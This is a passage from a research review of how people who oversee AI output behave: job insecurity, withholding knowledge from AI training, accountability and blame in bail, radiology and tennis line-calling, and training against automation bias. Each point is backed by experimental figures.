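These differences are modest. If engagement follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations would move an average worker from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. A gloomy temperament cannot explain the drop, because each worker is compared with themselves. But it could be explained by something else that changed at the same time, such as layoffs or a new manager, if that change both demoralised the worker and made the job feel less secure. Burnout could also make people more pessimistic about their prospects.

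The Gallup results fit the disengagement prediction better than the other four. An overseer who is worn out and applying for other jobs is unlikely to look hard for errors, especially in monitoring work where nothing happens for hours. But engagement surveys measure how people feel about their work, and Gallup did not check whether anyone's work got worse. Some people who have lost faith in an employer remain conscientious toward the applicants or patients whose cases they handle.

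Frequent AI users were more than twice as likely to fear for their jobs as occasional users. Workers whose job is to check AI output cannot choose to use it less. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 percentage points weaker among workers who felt respected and 11.1 points weaker among those who believed their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Makridis takes this as evidence that managers can ease the fear. That seems likely, though workers may also feel more respected in firms that have no plans to cut their jobs.

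### Training a possible replacement

Some overseers' corrections can become training data for the system that threatens their jobs. When a recruiter changes a score and explains why, the next version of the software may no longer need the correction. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) argue in *Labor as Capital* that workers in this position have a rational motive to hold back what they know.

Their model has two periods. Workers reveal knowledge while doing their jobs in the first, and the firm can use the records to train an AI before they bargain over pay in the second. A simplified version of the bargain is

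later wage = worker's share × (worker's output − what the AI can produce without the worker)

Suppose a worker produces 100 and gets half of what the firm gains by employing them. Without AI, the wage is 50. If an AI trained on the worker's records can produce 40 alone, the wage falls to 30, half of the remaining 60. If the worker had revealed less, so that the AI could produce only 20, the wage would be 40. Holding back also lowers the worker's output and pay at first, so it makes sense only if the later gain is larger than that loss.

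To see whether workers would behave this way, Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 US employees one of two videos about AI at work. Both showed AI doing office tasks, but only one explained that such systems can learn from recordings of employees. The explanation raised an index of unwillingness to share knowledge by 35% relative to the other group. Employees who heard it were more reluctant to document their work, demonstrate it on camera or accept more monitoring. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

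If overseers are similar, they may give worse explanations before they make worse decisions. A recruiter could correct a wrong score but leave the "reason" box empty. That would protect the candidate but omit information that could help improve the software. Leaving the wrong score in place would also harm the candidate. The experiment gives some reason to expect the milder response, although it mostly recorded what people said they would do.

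A later version of the study offered participants a $10 bonus for sharing their earlier survey answers. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of those who saw the explanation refused, compared with 25% of the others. The 971 participants came from a platform that pays people to answer surveys, so they could plausibly lose work to an AI that imitates respondents. This is the firmest evidence that people act on such a concern, but the participants were protecting their data and had no AI output to check. The experiment also varied what they knew about training data rather than how likely they were to be replaced.

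Reports of sabotage are harder to interpret. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes a survey for the AI company Writer in which 29% of employees admitted undermining their employer's AI strategy. Of these, 30% gave fear for their job as the main reason, or about 9% of all employees surveyed. The survey's broad definition of sabotage included using unapproved AI tools, which suggests impatience more than resistance. But some workers admitted to deliberately producing poor work to make AI look ineffective. Futurism reports that some tech workers in China have built tools to disrupt the creation of AI agents meant to replace staff.

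An overseer who wants an AI to fail could let more of its errors through rather than override it more often. Quietly correcting the errors makes the whole process look good, and the software may get the credit. Letting through a bad error that a customer or manager will notice does more damage to the software's reputation.

Employers can remove part of overseers' motive to hold back by promising not to train the system on their corrections, though the software will then improve more slowly. In Cullen and colleagues' model, the firm is sometimes better off making this promise, because it would otherwise lose more from what workers hold back than it gains from the AI.

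## Accountability, visibility and blame

Workers who oversee an AI system are usually accountable for their decisions, meaning that they have to answer to someone else for them. A manager may count their overrides, and a court may examine one of their decisions years later. This accountability may make their oversight more careful, depending on what they have to answer for.

### Answering for accuracy

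Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this remedy in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task much like the one in their 1999 experiment. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The type of accountability probably mattered because the task also involved steering, and a student who had to answer only for steering would have had good reason to leave the gauges to the aid.

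Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) proposed accountability as a remedy for automation bias in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, and the same group tested it on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully. Being held accountable in the experiment may also have added little, because pilots already answer for the safety of every real flight.

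Accountability helped in a simulated combat task with 52 students. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students made more identification errors with a decision aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time. This difference disappeared among students who had to answer for their performance.

Checking more carefully helps only if people have reliable information to check against. Skitka's students could consult gauges that were always right. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used a task with no such check. Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong about half the time. Some received fixed pay, while others lost 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each mistake on "high stakes" reviews and 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each mistake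 on "low stakes" ones.

On high-stakes reviews, participants who could earn a bonus switched to the AI's correct answers more often than those on fixed pay. They were no better at resisting its wrong answers, and on low-stakes reviews they were worse. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure made people rely on the AI more appropriately, but overall accuracy in telling fake reviews from genuine ones was 49% with the bonus and 48% without it, and guessing would have given about 50%.

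The evidence is also thin. The researchers rejected about three-quarters of submissions, for reasons such as inattention, which left 85 people in this experiment. In a second experiment with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words behind its advice. The benefit of high stakes was no longer significant, and people with low stakes were again worse at resisting wrong advice than those on fixed pay.

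Losing a bonus over wrong answers is a form of outcome accountability, or having to answer for how a decision turned out. Process accountability means having to justify how one reached the decision. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on both in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they decided, and whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift their own views toward it.

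Most of this research studied people dealing with other people rather than with automation, as Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject. If the findings carry over to automation, an employer should ask overseers to explain what they checked and avoid hinting at the answer it prefers. Hiding that preference is difficult because overseers can usually guess whether their manager wants the new software to succeed or wants proof that the human reviewer is worth paying for.

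### When others can see a worker agree with the AI

Almog tested what happens when an evaluator can see how much a worker relies on AI. In July 2025, he hired 450 experienced US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories. The job paid $10 for about half an hour. An HR specialist would then score the workers, and 30% of them would get an offer to repeat the job for $20.

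Workers chose a category for each of 50 images and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the recommendation differed, they could keep their answer or switch. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time.

For one group, the HR specialist would see only the share of final answers that were correct. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to favour whoever would be most accurate at the same task, with the same kind of AI help. Under those instructions, switching could help them only if it made their answers more accurate.

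| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers whose reliance was visible accepted less advice and did worse. They seem to have spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were not significantly more accurate. They also did not become better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Almog checked this by simulating the effect of cancelling, at random, 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. This cut their gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4. Workers whose reliance was visible actually gained 20.3 points, so their extra overrides were about as useful as random ones.

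A simple model in the paper explains why. Suppose a worker is 80% sure of an answer and the AI has an 85% chance of being right. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch. Now suppose the worker expects switching to look bad, and that this costs as much as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy. The rule becomes

switch if confidence in one's own answer ≤ AI's chance of being right − penalty for switching

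The worker now switches to the AI's answer only when less than about 75% sure of their own, and so keeps the weaker answer. Visibility made workers more willing to override the AI but no better at recognizing when it was wrong. This hurt performance because the AI was much better at the task than the workers.

Almog also tried to reassure some of the workers whose reliance was visible. He told them that the HR specialist knew they had all passed a screening and had good records on the platform. This made no measurable difference. Some workers later explained that the reassurance had raised expectations of them, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

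To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose one quality to highlight in public feedback that future employers might read. Among workers who expected the feedback to disclose whether they had used AI more than average, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of the others. Hard work remained the most popular choice in both groups, but the difference may mean that workers worried more about seeming unable to think for themselves than about seeming lazy.

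They had some reason to worry. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score other workers' profiles, and based part of their pay on how accurate a matched colleague would be in the next job. These scorers took off slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. This may not have been pure prejudice, since if two workers end up equally accurate, the one who switched less probably got more right alone. But the next job also came with AI help, so accuracy without AI should have mattered little beyond the overall accuracy already on the profile.

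Career prospects are only part of the explanation. In a companion experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did a similar task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew the caller would also compare their use of AI with other people's. This group used the AI's answers 4.5 percentage points less than the other half and was 2.7 points less accurate, even though the comparison did not affect what they could earn. They were also more likely to say the call made them uncomfortable.

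Many employers already have the data to recreate this experiment, because their software records whether an overseer accepted each output. A manager who displays override rates may only want to spot workers who approve outputs without checking them. Workers could respond by overriding more often, whether or not they find more errors, and oversight would then seem to have improved. Showing workers how many planted errors they caught and how many correct outputs they rejected would give them less reason to do this.

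### When following the AI protects the worker

Blame can also push workers toward agreement. The best threshold for overriding an AI depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, but a worker may go by how much blame each one brings. Such a worker overrides when

chance that the output is wrong > blame for a wrongful override / (blame for a wrongful override + blame for a missed error)

If a wrongful override and a missed error bring equal blame, a worker trying to minimize blame will override when the output is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful override brings three times as much blame, the worker needs to be 75% sure that the output is wrong. Neither threshold depends on the harm to the applicant or patient.

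*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found signs of this in Kentucky's courts. After an arrest, a judge there decides by phone, within minutes, whether the defendant must post money bail to leave jail. In early 2011, judges could already hear whether a simple points-based algorithm rated the defendant a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. From June 2011, a state law also recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the risk scores were calculated the same way as before.

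Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as a control group. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored before. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although judges can't have learned much about them from a low risk score.

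Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges protection from blame. It added little information about the defendant, because most judges already had the prediction. The public sees a mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but if a judge keeps a harmless person in jail, nobody finds out what that person would have done. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature if the released person commits a crime.

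Albright inferred this motive from the decisions and did not measure it. Judges may have complied because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because departing from the recommendation meant having to give a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. A newer abstract by Albright describes the effect more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which would cover these explanations too. Fear of criticism can also make judges more severe. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges were more likely to follow advice to detain.

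Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation. Hiring software with a "reason for override" box imposes the same requirement, which makes accepting a score quicker and safer than rejecting it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people missed more errors when they had to correct each figure they rejected. An employer that wants process accountability without this side effect could ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances.

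A mock-juror study published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025 measured blame directly. Participants read about a radiologist who was sued for missing an abnormality. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, reports that they were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible if an AI had detected it. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that they were more lenient if the AI had missed it too. They therefore blamed the radiologist more for wrongly overriding the AI than for missing an abnormality that the AI also missed, even though the harm to the patient was the same.

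Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the extra blame on radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. This makes sense because ignoring a warning is easier to defend if the system raises many false alarms. A hospital may therefore make it safer for radiologists to disagree with its AI by recording the system's error rates.

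A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied whether the radiologist read a scan once or twice. Its 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke. The AI flagged bleeding in the brain, but the radiologist saw none. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, as Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports.

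A more careful process can reduce blame even when the outcome is just as bad. This could encourage hospitals to add a second reading mainly because it looks good in court. The study did not test whether a second reading catches more errors.

These participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The research also measured the blame radiologists might face, but not how they respond to it. If they do respond, the effect may depend on whether the AI flags the scan. Dismissing a flag is risky, so radiologists would probably accept more false alarms. Reporting something the AI missed carries no such risk, but a radiologist who knows that jurors forgive mistakes the AI also made has less reason to search a scan it has cleared.

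Radiologists and Almog's freelancers face opposite incentives because different people judge them on different evidence. The HR specialist judging the freelancers saw how often each one had accepted the AI's advice across 50 images. Jurors see a single case, which reached court because someone was harmed, and in hindsight it is hard to excuse a radiologist for ignoring a correct warning. A recruiter could face both pressures, and might override a few routine scores to look independent but follow the software on a file that could end in a lawsuit.

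### Choosing which mistake to be caught making

Professional tennis shows how people at work respond when a machine can expose their mistakes. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera-based tracking system, would then show the whole stadium where the ball had landed. Here a machine corrected people, but the officials, like people who oversee AI, had to choose which mistake they would rather make.

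When an official wrongly calls a ball "out", the mistake is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call because play has stopped. The umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that too. Correcting a wrong "in" call usually settles who won the point.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) compared officials' original calls in 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them. When challenges were allowed, officials were more likely to call close balls "in". Wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, while wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls that landed just inside it. Across all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 points, which could be due to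 chance.

The officials therefore mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, as we would expect if their threshold had changed. They moved toward wrong "in" calls, which were less trouble to correct but more likely to be exposed. Challenges overturned about 34% of them, compared with only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so the officials don't seem to have been trying to avoid correction. Consistent with this account, after a public reversal within a match, officials became less likely to repeat that type of mistake, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

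Officials also showed no sign of becoming careless because a machine would catch their errors. However, nearly all the matches without challenges came earlier, which weakens the comparison. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant.

People who oversee AI may make a similar trade-off if their employer audits them. For a recruiter, wrongly interviewing an applicant wastes an hour, but wrongly rejecting one may lead to a complaint. A recruiter who expects an audit might therefore interview more borderline applicants, whatever the software recommends. The audit would change who gets an interview without making the recruiter any better at judging applicants.

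### Responsibility without control

The human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

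One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while an indicator on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation had helped make such mistakes likely.

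This seems to contradict Albright's finding that a recommendation protects the person who follows it. The difference may be in who or what else can be blamed. Kentucky's judges could point to a law, but a control-room operator can point only to a machine, whose maker may say that the operator was there to catch its failures. Following an AI may not protect a recruiter whose employer describes the software as "advisory".

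Elish draws on the history of accidents and did not test how the prospect of blame changes anyone's checking. By the formula above, an overseer who expects blame for every missed error, and none for wrongful overrides, should override on slight doubt. Expecting blame whatever happens gives an overseer no guidance on when to override, and neither expectation makes overseers better at finding errors.

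Being formally responsible also differs from feeling responsible. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people classified prices with the help of an AI. Some, chosen at random, also saw which features had led to each recommendation. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one.

Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with adopting fewer of the AI's wrong answers. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and assigned it more of the responsibility for the decision, and both were associated with adopting more wrong answers. They found no comparable effects on people's use of correct advice.

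The finding about responsibility is only a correlation. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they could not assign how responsible people felt, and someone who often follows a machine may come to see the decision as the machine's. Even if feeling responsible does matter, an employer may not be able to create that feeling by telling workers they are responsible. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring task in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help.

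### Accountability rules and the errors they encourage

The table lists the error each rule is likely to encourage. Only some of the studies counted errors, and the rest measured blame or inferred motives from decisions.

| What the worker answers for | Error it encourages | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of decisions | Neither, if the worker has a reliable way to check | Less automation bias in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight task; no gain in accuracy in Haduong and Smith's review task, where people could only guess |
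| How they reached each decision | Neither in principle | Lerner and Tetlock's review of research on decisions in general; mock jurors blamed a radiologist less after a second reading |
| Reasons for overrides only | Missed errors | More missed errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment when rejecting a figure took an extra step |
| How often they agree with the AI | Wrongful overrides | Almog's field experiment and its companion, both with an AI that was usually right |
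| Harm after departing from the AI | Missed errors, and acceptance of false alarms | Mock jurors' judgments; Albright's study of bail, which infers the motive |
| Mistakes that are awkward to correct in public | The mistake that is easier to put right | Almog and colleagues' study of tennis officials |
| Any failure of the system, with little control over it | Unclear, possibly wrongful overrides | Elish's accident histories, which do not test behaviour |

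## Training, knowledge of AI and practice with its errors

Accountability can give overseers a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't teach them how to recognize one, which training might do. Employers can offer at least four kinds of training, and signal detection theory suggests that they should have different effects.

| Training | Example for a recruiter | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
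| General AI literacy | A lesson on how language models work and why they make mistakes | Mainly the threshold, unless the lesson covers errors the recruiter will meet |
| Warnings | A notice that the scoring software is sometimes wrong | The threshold, and sensitivity too if the recruiter responds by reading more |
| Practice with errors | Files that the software scored wrongly, with feedback | Both, because the recruiter learns how often the software fails and what a failure looks like |
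| Training in the underlying job | Learning to assess applicants without the software | Sensitivity |

Real courses often mix these, so it is hard to tell which part worked. "AI literacy", a term that EU law also uses, can cover anything from a leaflet to a long course with exercises.

### Warnings

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning in a simulated hiring task with 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students. Participants twice chose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated each one. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise.

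All participants read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with 8.3 among those who read only the description. In the second, they spent about 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. Several other measures of checking did not differ significantly. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any of them.

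Neither message significantly improved participants' choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 suitable applicants out of five, which left little room to improve, so a harder task might have shown a benefit. The warned group rated their own decisions higher than the group that read only the description (4.3 compared with 3.7 on a five-point scale), so staff would probably have told their employer that the warning helped.

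Participants who checked more tended to choose better applicants, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The warning also told participants to check, so the extra clicks may have come more from following that instruction than from doubt. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, people told to stay sceptical performed worse, which is another reason not to assume that a warning is harmless.

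Teaching people about automation bias may work better than only telling them to verify a system's output. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation from 2000 in which some participants learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system's output. These participants performed better than those who only received prompts to verify it.

### Practice with errors

People seem to learn more from seeing a system fail than from hearing that it might. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this with a simulated spacecraft whose life-support system sometimes broke down. An automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid against the life-support readings.

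*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier experiment by the same group. Some participants encountered false diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid could fail. Those who had encountered false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, they did not seem to monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent and might have missed a fault.

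In a new experiment, Bahner and colleagues then trained people on missed faults instead. They told all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and should be checked. During training, half of the students also worked with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many they had detected. The results cover 23 students because one did not follow the instructions.

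In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practice group overlooked it. The warned group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. Practice is therefore most useful where the first missed error would do serious harm.

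The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, and those who had practised on missed faults did no better than the others. Similarly, a recruiter who has practised on CVs that the software misread may still trust its scores for video interviews.

A larger experiment tested whether receiving one false diagnosis from an aid makes people less likely to follow a later one. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) warned 88 engineering students that the aid was imperfect, and gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had received the earlier one followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20%).

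Among students who worked for about two hours before that final failure, trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered, but checking stayed high. Students who had seen the aid fail opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92%. Here too, a questionnaire about trust would have predicted behaviour poorly.

Five of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. An employer that monitors how many files a recruiter opens could easily mistake this for careful review.

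These experiments measured how often students missed errors and how often they checked the aid, but did not report how often they rejected correct diagnoses. Some of the benefit could therefore have come from students becoming more willing to reject any diagnosis, right or wrong. They probably also got better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, because checking gave them reliable evidence about whether the aid was right. Recruiters have no comparable way to check whether an applicant would be good at the job.

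Feedback may also be essential, because people can't learn from an error they haven't noticed. That may be why early errors made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, was more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with the Berlin results if "prevented" means eliminated, since some trained students still missed errors. The conclusion would be too strong if it meant that training has no effect.

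### General AI literacy

A short lesson about AI can make people reject more of its output without helping them choose what to reject. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this on 36 final-year high school students in Estonia. One group spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the other read only a brief introduction. Every student then worked on eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

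The table adds estimates of sensitivity and threshold, calculated from the group averages.

| | Introduction only | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Threshold, c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The fall in accepted errors could easily be due to chance, but the rise in wrongful overrides was statistically significant. A general increase in suspicion after reading the text would explain the students' lower threshold. The estimates of sensitivity are too rough to show that the text made students worse at judging answers, but there is no sign that it made them better.

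Other short texts have worked. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text, tested by Morrill and Noetel (2023), that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who reduced over-reliance by cautioning people that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. The caution may have helped because it told people when to be suspicious. For a recruiter, "the software misreads foreign qualifications" could be a more useful warning than "AI makes mistakes".

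Longer lessons may also do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 who had taken a two-hour AI literacy lesson with 40 who had not. The trained pupils solved more science problems with a language model's help and were better at judging its good answers. This is more encouraging than a general rise in suspicion would be, but results from teenagers in a science class may not apply to staff reviewing benefit claims.

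People who know more about AI do not simply rely on it less. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Most participants then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

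The estimated chance of switching after seeing the AI's recommendation was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

If so, a short course could turn a wary novice into an overconfident user. But the study compared different people and did not train anyone. It also combined switching after correct and incorrect advice into one measure, so the most knowledgeable people may have rejected mainly bad advice or more advice of every kind. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

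### Physicians trained to use AI

Professionals remain vulnerable to bad AI advice even after a substantial course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

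The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the other's contained errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the harm was confined to the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases.

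The trial does not show that the training failed, because both groups had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians and compare their performance.

AI-trained physicians can also underuse good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, 58 physicians worked either with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

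*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, found that displaying accuracy ratings beside the AI's advice raised scores by 7.6 points. These physicians therefore still benefited from help beyond their training.

Some sensible-sounding lessons could also backfire. Literacy courses often tell people to check an AI's sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. They also rated whether each source supported the model's answer.

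When physicians disagreed with wrong advice, they kept their own correct answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. A supporting citation also raised the rate at which they adopted correct advice from 34% to 77%. The physicians' own ratings partly determined which citations counted as supporting, so some may have rated a citation as supporting because the answer had already convinced them. Still, a source can appear to support a wrong answer, and checking that it exists and is on topic won't reveal this.

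### Training in the underlying job

Knowing the job should help an overseer more directly than knowing about AI. It also affects whether an overseer who spots an error can correct it. Students in Puppart and Aru's study rejected wrong recommendations 69 times, but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases and made their own mistake in the other 47.

*What is Human in Judgment?* gave Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations, and the civilians after 23%. Cadets learn about both AI and military decisions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge.

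The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. The civilians responded almost equally to both descriptions.

The researchers suggest that the cadets' training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets may have switched less because they were better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds without advice, they were right 77% of the time. The civilians were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, so they had good reason to defer to almost any adviser. Another difference is that the civilians took part three years earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

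Experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice, though not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
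|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI was right, so the very experienced radiologists seem to have been better at telling when it was wrong, not just more likely to reject its suggestions in general. But they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where it was wrong, and moderate experience made little difference.

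Experience is also not the same as training. People who stay in radiology for decades may differ from those who leave, and their confidence can lead them to discount good advice, as it did for the forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues. None of these studies randomly assigned some overseers to receive more training in the job itself, so the evidence for such training comes mainly from comparing people who already differed in skill.

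### How long the benefits last

Practice with a system's errors, combined with feedback, has the best experimental support of the four. The strongest evidence comes from engineering students who used a simulated aid that predates modern AI, and researchers tracked the benefit for about two hours at most. Kupfer and colleagues' participants had no more than ten minutes for each hiring task, and Puppart and Aru's students began their puzzles soon after reading the text. The abstract of the flawed-advice trial doesn't give the interval between the physicians' course and the test.

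There is no good evidence that training still helps several months later. The effects could fade sooner at work than in the laboratory, because an overseer may go for weeks without seeing an error. If a software update fixes the mistakes that staff practised on and introduces others, the training could also direct their attention to the wrong places.

Employers could address both problems by planting a few errors in the normal workload and telling overseers afterwards which ones they missed. Including surprising but correct outputs, as Peh and colleagues recommend for their test, would give overseers practice in leaving correct work alone. This would train overseers repeatedly and measure whether the training works, but the employer would have to make sure that no planted error reached a real applicant or patient.

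### Losing the skill to judge

An overseer's skill can decline while the AI does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators practise less as a system does more, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

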